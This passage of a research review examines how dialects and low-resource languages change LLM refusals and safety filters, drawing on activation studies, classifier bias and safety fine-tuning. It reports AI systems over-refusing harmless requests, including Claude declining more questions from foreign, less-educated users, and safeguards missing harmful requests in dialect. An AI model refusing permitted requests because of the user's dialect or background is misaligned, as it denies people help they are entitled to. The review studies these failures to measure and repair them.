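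This suggests that the cause of failure changes with the language. In the third tier, information about harm is present in the activations even where the model rarely refuses, as the surface-cue argument predicts. In the lowest tier, the harm signal breaks down. The third-tier evidence is limited because the harmless twins replaced the harmful phrases, so the classifier may have learned to spot particular words. A model can also hold information that doesn't affect its decisions.

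Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between each language's harm signal and the English one. At 0° the two signals point in the same direction, and at 90° they are unrelated. The angles were about 40° to 65° for languages in the top tier and 85° to 90° for those in the lowest. They conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact in low-resource languages but receives too little input to activate.

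### Do the results conflict?

Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. Wang and colleagues tested models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in languages including German and Chinese, and found nearly parallel directions. Ifebi and colleagues also tested both models and both languages but found angles of at least 40°, so the choice of models can't explain the difference.

The two teams' results probably differ because they found their directions in different ways. Wang and colleagues subtracted average activations, using only harmful prompts that the model tended to refuse. Ifebi and colleagues used the weights of trained classifiers. With only 770 prompts and several thousand numbers in each activation, many different sets of weights can fit the data, so two classifiers may differ even when the underlying signal is the same. Training two classifiers on separate halves of the English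 prompts would test this. If their weights were also 40° apart, the angle between English and German would be little evidence of a difference between the languages.

Differences in method do not fully explain the gap between the Indian and African results. The share-kept formula gives 53% to 60% for the Indian languages in Sarvam-30B and less than 10% for most of the African comparisons. Both calculations use differences between averages from the middle of a network. Kompella and Mahajan's matched twins would have given a cleaner harm signal, and measuring a single layer can miss a signal that peaks elsewhere, as Ivanova found for Bashkir. But the gap is large, and the most likely reason is how well the models handle the languages. Sarvam's developers built their model for Indian languages, while the African study used small models that nobody had specifically trained to refuse in Twi or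 Hausa.

On this reading, the studies differ in how well the model handles the language tested. If it handles the language well, the harm signal is nearly the same as in English and the refusal is lost between that signal and the reply, whereas in languages it handles poorly, the signal is weak or absent. Ivanova's Belarusian results fall in between. Some exceptions call for caution, as Swahili kept 27% of the English signal in Llama but none in Mistral or Qwen2.5.

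None of these studies changed the safety data, so they can show where a refusal fails but not why. One would expect safety training mostly in English to produce a late, language-specific route to refusal, but uneven pretraining might produce it too.

### No measurements on dialects yet

Searches of arXiv in October 2026 found no study that measured a harm or refusal direction on dialect prompts. Researchers have instead looked for directions that represent dialect itself. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) computed one from paired inputs in African American English and standard English, and used it to steer models towards replies that matched the user's dialect. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) did something similar for Arabic, and found the neurons most associated with dialect were concentrated in late layers.

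Sarvam-30B also produces its refusals in late layers, so dialect could interfere there, but the studies used different models and nobody has tested the connection. The results on whole languages make a late failure more likely than a missing harm signal, at least for dialects that a model understands well. The harm directions for Hindi and English have a cosine similarity of about 0.90, so those for Singlish and standard English are probably even closer. A dialect that the model knows poorly, perhaps Moroccan Arabic, could behave more like a low-resource language.

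A direct test would need the same harmful requests in both varieties. Subtracting the average activation for the standard versions from the average for the dialect versions gives a shift d, and its component along the refusal direction r is

d · r / |r|.

A negative value would mean the dialect moves the model away from refusing. As in the toy model, a small shift might barely change the refusal rate. Repeating the calculation with harmless requests would show whether the dialect moves the model towards refusing them.

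## Can dialect also cause too many refusals?

Inherited norms can also make a system block harmless text because of its dialect. Much of the early evidence comes from classifiers that detect abusive social media posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced part of the problem to the people who labelled the training examples.

### How annotators and classifiers judged tweets

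Sap and colleagues studied two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. Crowdworkers had sorted the tweets into categories such as hateful, offensive, abusive and none of these. The researchers estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, using the same kind of detector that Deas and colleagues later ran on pretraining text. The higher this estimate, the more often crowdworkers had labeled the tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger one).

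The correlations alone do not prove that the annotators were biased. The compilers of the smaller collection started from a list of hate-speech terms, which may have made its sample of the dialect unusual. Sap and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on each collection and compared its mistakes on new tweets. "White-aligned" is the detector's name for English typical of white users.

| Collection and mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
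|---|---|---|
| Smaller: wrongly marked as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller: wrongly marked as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger: wrongly marked as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The classifier trained on the smaller collection was stricter with African American English, raising far more false alarms and missing fewer offensive tweets. These figures are measured against the annotators' labels, so harmless tweets that the annotators had marked as offensive don't count as false alarms.

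When Sap and colleagues ran the same classifier on 56 million other tweets, it rated those in African American English 38.7% likely to be offensive on average, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned ones. This comparison assumes that the average tweet is equally inoffensive in both varieties, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

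Single words can have a large effect on toxicity scores. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as inoffensive. But nearly all the correlations between dialect and labels remained when Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing any particular word, so the bias did not depend on a single term.

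They also tested whether annotators would judge tweets differently if they knew the dialect. New crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third also saw the author's likely race. The share who said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone was 42.5% in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. Knowing the dialect did not significantly change whether annotators felt offended themselves.

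The second and third groups also read in their instructions that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Some annotators may have followed this hint without thinking much about the dialect. Either way, the same tweets received different labels under different instructions, so classifiers trained on the different sets of labels would learn different norms.

### A dialect marker in the toy model

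Labels like these could teach a model to treat the dialect itself as a sign of harm. The toy model of refusal needs one more term to represent this. Let d be 1 for a request in dialect and 0 for any other, with a weight w<sub>d</sub>:

P(refuse) = σ(w<sub>h</sub>·h + w<sub>s</sub>·s + w<sub>d</sub>·d − 4).

Take the even split, with weights of 4 on harm and 4 on familiar wording. A harmful request in dialect has h = 1 and s = 0.3, and a harmless one has 0 for both. The refusal rates in dialect then depend on the new weight:

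| Weight on the dialect marker | Harmless request refused | Harmful request refused |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| 0 | 1.8% | 76.9% |
| +2 | 11.9% | 96.1% |

The direction of the error depends on which labels the dialect had in training. If annotators often marked harmless dialect text as offensive, the weight will be positive and the model will refuse too often. If dialect appeared mainly in friendly conversations with helpful answers, the weight could be negative and the model would refuse too rarely. If the training data contained no dialect, nothing in training pushes the weight away from zero, and only the loss of familiar wording affects refusals.

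A positive weight does not help the model separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because it adds the same amount to both. Inside σ, harmful and harmless requests are 8 units apart in the standard variety and 5.2 in dialect, whatever the value of w<sub>d</sub>. With a weight of +2, the model refuses a larger share of harmless requests and a smaller share of harmful ones in dialect than in the standard variety, where the rates are 1.8% and 98.2%.

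### False alarms in image filters

Besides finding that dialects changed how much harm each text filter caught, Kim and colleagues' study of image generators tested the filters on harmless prompts. The researchers adapted 2,400 ordinary photo captions into prompts and converted them into the same five dialects. The first row below gives the share of harmless prompts that each filter flagged in standard English, and the other rows give the change from that share in percentage points.

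| Variety | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI's moderation filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| African American English | +16.8 | +4.3 | −0.1 |
| Chicano English | +28.2 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Singlish | +5.7 | +4.8 | 0.0 |
| Indian English | +0.1 | −2.5 | 0.0 |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 | +2.7 | 0.0 |

NSFW-T flagged nearly a third of the harmless prompts in African American English. In one example, its score for a prompt for a photo of an unmade bed rose from 0.07 in standard English to 0.69 in the dialect, past the threshold of 0.5. But it flagged only about half as many harmless prompts in Jamaican English as in standard English, so non-standard English does not always increase false flags.

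Random typos that moved the text as far from the original as each dialect did changed NSFW-T's false-alarm rate by less than half a point, so the filter seems to react to particular dialect features. But typos alone raised LatentGuard's false-alarm rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, so most of its increase for African American English and Singlish could be a reaction to unfamiliar text of any kind.

The largest figure in the table, for Chicano English, is also the least certain. The embedding model gave the harmless Chicano prompts an average similarity of 0.61 to their originals, only slightly above the 0.56 it gave two unrelated harmless prompts from the same category. However, the back-translation check suggested that the Chicano prompts had kept their meaning.

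Biased labels cannot explain all the false alarms. Kim and colleagues trained their own filter on standard English alone, and it still flagged too many harmless dialect prompts, even though no annotator had labelled a dialect prompt for it. This may be because the harmless training prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a different dataset. A filter could learn to treat a tidy caption style as a sign of safety, and a dialect version would lack that sign. In the toy model, caption style would be a surface cue with a negative weight.

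The false alarms also affected the finished images. PromptGuard, which adds a safety instruction to the text that guides the image generator, appeared to disrupt the images for 20% of harmless standard prompts and 40% to 50% of harmless dialect prompts. Kim and colleagues counted an image as disrupted if the safeguard made it match the requested scene much less closely, so some cases may be ordinary losses of quality. A second safeguard, which acts while the image is forming, disrupted about 1% of images or fewer in every variety.

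### Disinformation detectors and 50 dialects

Many studies of harmful content use measures, such as the F1 score, that do not separate false alarms from missed harm. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 disinformation detectors on about 195,000 texts in 50 English dialects, made by applying grammatical rules to examples from nine existing datasets. Converting human-written texts into dialect lowered the detectors' F1 scores by 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points. Scores on AI-written texts stayed about the same.

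A lower F1 score could mean that a detector missed more false stories or flagged more true ones. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90 of 100 false stories and 90 of 100 true ones. Missing four more false stories would lower its average F1 from 90% to 88%, and so would flagging four more true ones. The two errors affect people very differently, because only false alarms lead a service to suppress true stories.

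A dialect's distance from Standard American English does not clearly explain the size of its drop. The English of south-east England had one of the largest drops, although Lucas and colleagues describe it elsewhere as close to Standard American English. Texts produced by applying grammatical rules may also differ from what speakers of a dialect would write. *DIA-HARM* is evidence that dialect can affect a harm detector, but it does not measure refusals.

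### The cost of caution in other languages

A chatbot can be too cautious without refusing, for example by leaving out useful details. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tried to measure this loss of helpfulness in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They used harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They gave each question to an ordinary chatbot and to a version without its refusal direction, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful.

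They define the safety cost in a language as the rate at which the version without refusals wins. A rate of 50% means the two versions are equally helpful, and a higher rate means the safeguards made the answers worse.

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other languages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
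| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safeguards are consistently worse for users of languages other than English, but only Gemma and Qwen2.5 clearly show this pattern. Even for these two models, the judge generally preferred the version with safeguards, though by a smaller margin outside English. On average, it chose the version without safeguards less than 50% of the time in every language.

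The difference seems to involve the safeguards. On ordinary requests that did not look dangerous, it shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, it remained at 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. On the hardest set of questions, the difference closely followed the number of refusals. On the other two sets, refusals explained little of it, and when both versions answered, the judge usually favoured the one with more practical or complete information.

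Yoon and colleagues also report a "double penalty", in which a model is both less helpful in a language and less protective against harmful requests. Their tables show both effects in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language. For Gemma, the loss of protection in four languages was only one to two percentage points, or three to seven prompts out of 315. The evidence is therefore much stronger for unequal helpfulness than for unequal protection.

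In a separate experiment, they trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. They added 20,000 English safety examples for one version and 20,000 ordinary examples in six languages for the other. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in the four other languages with usable results. Safety training in English therefore reduced the model's helpfulness more in English than it did on average in the other languages. This fits the idea that what a model learns from safety data carries over only partly to other languages, although here that benefited the people who use them.

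### When users describe themselves

Information about the user can also make a model hold back. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They placed a short biography of the user before each question and counted a refusal whenever the model chose none of the answers. The rates for Claude were:

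| User | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| No biography | 3.6% |
| American, more educated | 3.3% |
| American, less educated | 3.0% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.8% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% |

Claude refused about three times as often when the user was both foreign and less educated, but neither trait alone had much effect. It declined to tell a less-educated Russian user which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, but answered "nuclear" when the prompt included no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of questions for every group.

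These results are not a direct test of dialect, because the biographies stated the user's background and the questions were in standard English. Some biographies did contain non-standard English. The less-educated American wrote "schoolin'" and "ain't", yet Claude refused him slightly less often than it did when there was no biography. All three models are now old, so the 10.9% figure is not a reliable estimate for current ones.

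Similarly, Haq and Saldías found that stating a user's race affected Gemma's refusals, but an instruction in African American English made little difference. A model may respond more strongly to an explicit description of a person than to dialect that suggests the same background.

### How one community can face both errors

A service's guard model might have learned from labels that treat a dialect as offensive, while the chatbot behind it learned refusal from examples in standard English. The guard would then block too many harmless requests in that dialect, and the chatbot would answer too many of the harmful ones that the guard missed.

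Suppose that the guard catches 70% of harmful requests in both varieties but wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests in the standard variety and 12% in dialect. The chatbot behaves like the toy model with an even split and no dialect marker. If the two parts make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Variety | Harmless requests blocked or refused | Harmful requests that neither part stops |
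|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Dialect | 13.6% | 6.9% |

A real guard that flags more harmless requests in a dialect would probably catch more harmful ones too. But the extra protection can be small compared with the added false alarms. NSFW-T caught 4.5 points more of the harmful prompts in Chicano English than in standard English, and flagged 28.2 points more of the harmless ones.

The two errors do not always hurt the same people. If a service refuses a harmless request, it hurts the person who wrote it. If it helps someone commit fraud, it hurts the victim, who may speak any dialect. Both errors hurt the same community when a filter blocks its members' ordinary speech and also misses abuse aimed at them in their own dialect.

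Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, looked for both errors in five moderation systems and eleven languages. They used harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and hateful statements without slurs or profanity. These are the error rates of two guard models in three of the languages:

| Language | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed |
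|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 56.7% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 77.1% |

PolyGuard made both errors more often in Arabic than in English. The comparison covers languages and scripts, not dialects, and it uses the guards outside their intended task of judging requests to a chatbot. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds safety systems, but the test statements and human labels came from earlier, independent research.

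Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each guard separated hateful statements from harmless ones, regardless of the threshold for flagging. PolyGuard scored 0.87 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin script, where 0.5 is chance. Changing the threshold for Arabic or Hindi would therefore mostly trade missed hateful statements for wrongly flagged harmless ones, or the reverse, much as removing the dialect marker trades one error for the other in the toy model.

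Publishing only one error rate can hide this problem. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged fewer harmless statements in Latin-script Hindi than in any other language, but it also missed more than three-quarters of the hateful ones, the highest share in any of the eleven languages. A report on false alarms alone would make users of Latin-script Hindi look the best served.

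## What has been done to repair the gap?

If refusal weakens in dialect because safety data contain too little dialect, adding some should strengthen it. A before-and-after comparison is a weak test of this, because extra safety data in any variety might have helped. A better test compares two copies of a model, one trained on dialect examples and the other on the same number of standard ones. Kim and colleagues came close to this with image filters, where a 1% share of dialect in the training data removed nearly all of the difference in false alarms. Attempts to repair the gap in chatbots are harder to interpret.

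### Safety training in Singlish

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, trained SEA-Lion v2.1, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted for South-East Asian languages, to produce less toxic text in Singlish. They compared three training methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), has the model imitate example answers. The other two start from a copy of the model and track how much more or less probable each answer y to a request x becomes during training:

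g(y) = log P<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) − log P<sub>start</sub>(y | x).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a pair of answers and raises σ(β[g(good) − g(bad)]), which depends only on the difference between the two g values. β controls how strongly the model reacts. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) is named after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. It uses single answers labelled good or bad, not pairs. For a good answer it raises σ(β[g(y) − z]), and for a bad one σ(β[z − g(y)]). The reference point z estimates how far the model's answers in general have drifted since training began.

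An invented example, with β = 1 and z = 0, shows how the methods differ:

| Change in refusal, g | Change in harmful answer, g | DPO value | KTO value, refusal | KTO value, harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| −3 | −5 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

In the second row, the refusal has become about 20 times less probable. DPO rates the two rows equally because the harmful answer's probability has fallen even further, whereas KTO penalises the loss of the refusal. Lim and colleagues also devised KTO-S, which changes how the drift term enters the calculation. It made training steadier but did not improve the results.

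SFT followed by KTO worked best. It needed fewer examples than DPO, and DPO also sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts. On the Singlish test, the refusal rate rose from 9.3% to 99.6%, and measured toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of about 83%. The paper's headline figure for the reduction in toxicity is 99%, which fits the refusal rate better. If both measurements describe the same replies, nearly all of the remaining toxicity came from replies that counted as refusals. Some of these may have repeated the offensive text, or the classifier may have made mistakes.

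That classifier was LionGuard, which Foo and Khoo (2025) built to detect unsafe content in Singapore's local English. Foo and Khoo also worked on the training study. A classifier built for the dialect is a sensible choice, but toxicity is different from refusal. A polite explanation of how to commit fraud is not toxic, and a model can avoid toxic language by changing the subject.

SEA-Lion had received no explicit safety alignment, which explains why it refused so little at first. Its improvement shows that safety training works in Singlish, but it doesn't show that training in standard English would have failed there. Lim and colleagues had no matching standard English prompts and no copy of the model trained on standard English alone. After their Singlish training, the model's scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same, and its toxicity fell on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly standard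 English statements about minority groups. The effect of the training seems to have carried over from dialect to standard English, which is encouraging for transfer in the other direction too.

### Five Arabic-capable models

Zbib and colleagues measured refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts before and after each repair. Their main test had 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts, mostly in Modern Standard Arabic. Training on refusals alone made the models refuse nearly everything, so the researchers mixed in helpful answers to harmless requests. For each model, they chose the mixture that led to the fewest refusals of harmless prompts while keeping refusals of harmful ones at 90% or higher. They then tried adding direct preference optimization (DPO).

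Each pair of figures below gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused. The last column gives the separation for each pair, which measures how well the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. To calculate it, each refusal rate p is converted to log(p/(1 − p)), the corresponding value inside σ in the toy model, and the value for harmless prompts is subtracted from the value for harmful ones. A model that simply becomes stricter refuses more of both kinds of prompt and gains little separation.

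| Model | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Separation at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 | 3.3, 4.1, 3.6 |
| Fanar | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | no direct measurement | 2.0, 4.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 | 3.5, 3.8, 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 | 3.2, 3.8, 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 | 3.2, 4.0, 4.0 |

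Mixed SFT improved the separation in every model, but only ALLaM and Fanar improved on both rates. The other three refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as before. DPO made Llama stricter and both Qwen models more lenient, but didn't change the separation for Qwen 7B.

Zbib and colleagues conclude that no single training recipe suits every model. The models start with different weaknesses, so the same recipe can correct one and overcorrect another. When trained on 95% helpful examples and 5% refusals, ALLaM refused 92.4% of harmful prompts in one set of runs, but Fanar refused only 79.0%. Adding Llama Guard 3 slightly raised refusals of harmful prompts in most of the original models but lowered them in four of the five models after supervised fine-tuning. A guard that only blocks prompts could not reduce refusals, so something else in the set-up must also have changed.

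The best choice also depends on what a service is for. Raising the target for refusing harmful prompts from 90% to 95% increased refusals of harmless prompts by 8 to 23 percentage points, and no version of Fanar reached 95%. The search covered six mixtures for ALLaM but only three for Llama and each Qwen model, so a better mixture may exist for some of them.

### Does safety training in standard Arabic reach other forms?

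A smaller test put the same 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts into several forms of Arabic. It is one of the few direct comparisons between a standard variety and a dialect that reports both error rates. The figures again give harmless refusals first, then harmful ones:

| Model | Modern Standard Arabic | Egyptian | Arabizi | Arabizi after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 10.8 / 94.8 | 31.3 / 95.2 | 45.0 / 70.0 | 43.3 / 74.8 |
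| Fanar | 5.8 / 93.3 | 7.7 / 88.1 | 3.3 / 43.8 | 2.5 / 53.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0 / 94.3 | 24.8 / 86.7 | 49.6 / 83.8 | 57.1 / 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.0 / 86.2 | 8.3 / 71.4 | 14.6 / 22.9 | 19.6 / 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0 / 88.6 | 7.5 / 73.8 | 8.3 / 30.0 | 11.2 / 43.3 |

Four of the five models refused fewer harmful prompts in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic, with refusal rates 5 to 15 points lower, and all five refused more harmless ones. The effects were usually smaller in Levantine Arabic. Testing only harmful prompts would have missed the effect of Egyptian on ALLaM, which refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts as it did in standard Arabic.

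The harmful training examples, all in Modern Standard Arabic, raised every model's refusal rate on harmful Arabizi prompts by 5 to 13 points, but no model reached 90%. This partial transfer would be expected if models inherit the norms of their training data, but also if they understand Arabizi poorly. Zbib and colleagues point out that they would need to train on native Arabizi examples before attributing the gap to the data. They used software to convert the prompts, and their automatic judge was least reliable on Arabizi, although its errors are too few to explain a fall from 88.6% to 30.0%.

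### Quantity, quality and fluency in Hausa

When a model writes a language badly, additional safety examples may also have to teach it that language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5 7B in Hausa. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset, and people corrected 3,000 of them. Gemini judged the replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and scored the quality of the Hausa from 0 to 1.

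| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Quality of replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 25.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 0.24 |
| SFT, all 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 0.35 |
| SFT and DPO, 3,000 corrected | 11.0% | 25.5% | 0.02 |
| SFT and DPO, all 10,000 | 11.0% | 23.5% | 0.04 |

The table omits the refusal rate on harmful prompts because it was 100% in every row, including the first. The untrained model often repeated words from the prompt or wrote nonsense, and the judge counted such replies as safe, so the refusal rate showed no gap to repair. Quality scores show that SFT taught the model to decline in more fluent Hausa, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless prompts.

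Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples helped SFT on every measure. Whether quantity matters more than quality is still unclear, because the study had no run with 3,000 uncorrected examples or 10,000 corrected ones. The extra examples did little for DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that each extra pair contained two safe answers, so the model learned little from them about the boundary between safe and unsafe.

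They attribute the poor Hausa after DPO to the method's training on the difference between answers, which doesn't directly train the model to keep a good answer probable. The second row of the KTO example illustrates the problem. But the DPO models' scores are so close to the untrained model's that DPO may have undone the SFT stage. A technical fault that skipped the SFT stage would produce the same pattern.

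The helpfulness scores also warrant caution. When asked about *dahu*, a Hausa food made from millet, one SFT model replied fluently that it was an organisation responsible for animals, and the judge marked the answer as helpful. No Hausa speakers checked the labels.

### Training guards for African languages

A developer can also repair the guard model without changing the chatbot. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages for this purpose. A language model wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts for each local scenario, software translated them, and native speakers checked the labels and translations. Because the harmless and harmful prompts share a setting, a guard model cannot classify them well by topic alone.

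Existing guards did badly in the African languages. Nearly half had an F1 score of 0.53 or less, about what guessing would achieve when harmful and harmless prompts are equally common. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the others mostly flagged harmless ones. The best open model, with a score of 0.91, was AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general chatbot with extra pretraining in African languages. Its success suggests that proficiency in the language may matter more than specialised safety training.

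Azime and colleagues trained a guard model with 270 million parameters and found it competitive with models up to 30 times larger. One of these, ShieldGemma 9B, was easy to match because it averaged only 0.53. Still, a small guard takes little compute to run, and a service could add one for a particular language without retraining its chatbot.

They also trained two chatbots on the prompts paired with suitable replies. In the African languages, Tiny Aya Earth's F1 score for telling harmful from harmless prompts rose from 0.76 to 0.87, and its replies shifted from broken text towards proper refusals. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B improved mainly on the English versions. The test scenarios were new, but the same software wrote and translated both the test and training prompts, so the gains may be smaller on prompts that people write. Because the training data mixed English with African languages, it is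 unclear how much the African-language examples contributed.

### Rewriting dialect before the safety check

A service could instead convert each request into the standard variety and run its safety check on that version. This approach would need no new safety data in the dialect. In the toy model, converting the request restores the familiar wording, so s goes from 0.3 back to 1. With equal weights on harm and wording, refusal of a harmful request rises from 76.9% to 98.2%.

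The benefit of rewriting depends on how much of a request's harmful meaning it preserves and on whether the model relies on surface cues. If rewriting reduces h from 1 to 0.8, a model that relies on surface cues still benefits, with a refusal rate of 96.1%. But a model that relies only on meaning (weights of 8 and 0) already refuses 98.2% of harmful dialect requests, and the same reduction would lower that to 91.7%.

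Rewriting a dialect prompt into the standard variety is likely to soften some of its harmful language. Lemofouet and colleagues found that machine translation into Hausa weakened harmful language, and had people restore it in the corrected examples. Zbib and colleagues had 120 converted Arabic prompts checked, and 7 were invalid or had changed meaning. Both studies converted text from the standard variety into a dialect or another language, so they are only a rough guide to the errors of rewriting dialect into the standard variety. A model asked to do the rewriting may also refuse, as Gemini did with some translations for *SalamahBench*.

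*Colloquial Singaporean English Style Transfer with Fine-Grained Explainable Control* (2025) shows that conversion involving Singlish is feasible. Starting from human-annotated examples, several language models took turns writing, criticising and refining conversions to build a dataset of 140,000 examples. Human evaluations supported the method's precision, but precise control of style is not evidence that a safety check works better after conversion.

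The English versions of the prompts that Azime and colleagues used give a rough upper limit on what translation could achieve. A perfect translator would recover those English prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored how safely each model handled both versions, from 0 to 100:

| Model | African languages | English | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 |
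| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 |

The strongest model has little room to improve, and an imperfect translator could make it worse. The weaker models could improve more, but part of their higher English score comes from writing better replies in English, which a rewritten safety check would not provide. Dialects would probably gain less, because they are closer to the standard variety than these languages are to English.

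If a service rewrites requests, it makes sense to use the rewritten text only for the safety check and have the chatbot answer the original, so that the user gets an answer to what they wrote. Checking both versions and blocking a request if either looks harmful would catch some of the meaning lost in rewriting, but it would also combine many of the false alarms from the two checks.

### Why a general suspicion of dialect would discriminate

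The easiest way to raise refusals of requests written in dialect is to make the system stricter whenever it detects dialect. In the toy model, this is a positive weight on the dialect marker, which raises refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so they account for nearly all the extra refusals. If 100 of every 100,000 requests in a dialect are harmful, giving the marker a weight of +2 makes the model refuse about 19 more of the harmful requests and about 10,100 more of the harmless ones. That is more than 500 additional harmless requests refused for each additional harmful one.

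People who speak the dialect would bear nearly all of that burden. The system would treat them worse because of how their community writes, whatever they asked for, and in many places dialect is closely tied to race, nationality or class. Anyone who also writes the standard variety, including someone with bad intentions, could avoid the extra scrutiny by switching to it, which would leave the scrutiny on speakers who are less confident in the standard. Strengthening the internal harm signal, as Kompella and Mahajan did in Sarvam-30B, is fairer because it targets the content of the request, as long as it does not also increase refusals of harmless dialect requests.

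### What a sound test needs

A sound test starts with requests that native speakers write in both varieties. A researcher could describe the purpose of each request and have speakers put it in their own words, so that the dialect version isn't a translation. Other speakers would then confirm that the two versions ask for the same thing and sound natural. Each harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart on the same subject, as in the work by Azime and colleagues, so that the test measures how often the model refuses each kind.

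Matched requests allow a more sensitive analysis than two separate percentages. Let b be the number of harmful requests that a model refuses only in the standard version, and c the number that it refuses only in dialect. If dialect makes no difference, b and c should be about equal, and

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

should usually lie between −2 and 2. With 400 requests, b = 40 and c = 20, the refusal rate is 5 points lower in dialect and z is about 2.6, which would rarely happen by chance. A second standard wording of each request would show how many answers change after any rewording.

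The test also needs to check comprehension, for example by having the model restate each request in the standard variety and having native speakers mark whether it understood. The labels should separate refusals, harmful answers, and muddled or irrelevant replies, as *TukaBench* does.

People who know the dialect have to check the judge as well. In a balanced sample from the study by Zbib and colleagues, the automatic judge labeled 16.7% of replies to harmless prompts and 82.0% of replies to harmful ones as refusals. Human annotators put the figures at 23.3% and 76.7%, so the judge made the models look better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The annotators agreed on only 75% of replies to Arabizi prompts, compared with 89% overall, so one annotator per reply is not enough.

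A model used as a judge may also refuse to grade replies. When Azime and colleagues tried Gemini 3.8 Flash as a judge, it failed to return a verdict on 5% of replies to harmful prompts in English and 36% in the African languages. Dropping those replies would remove different shares of the most serious cases from the English and African-language results.

To find the cause of the gap, a researcher could train three copies of the same model. The first would get extra safety examples in the standard variety, the second would get the same examples in dialect, and the third would get an equal amount of ordinary dialect text. If the second copy improved most at refusing harmful dialect requests, without refusing more harmless ones, a lack of safety data in dialect would be the likely cause. If the third did just as well, the model had mainly needed to learn the dialect.
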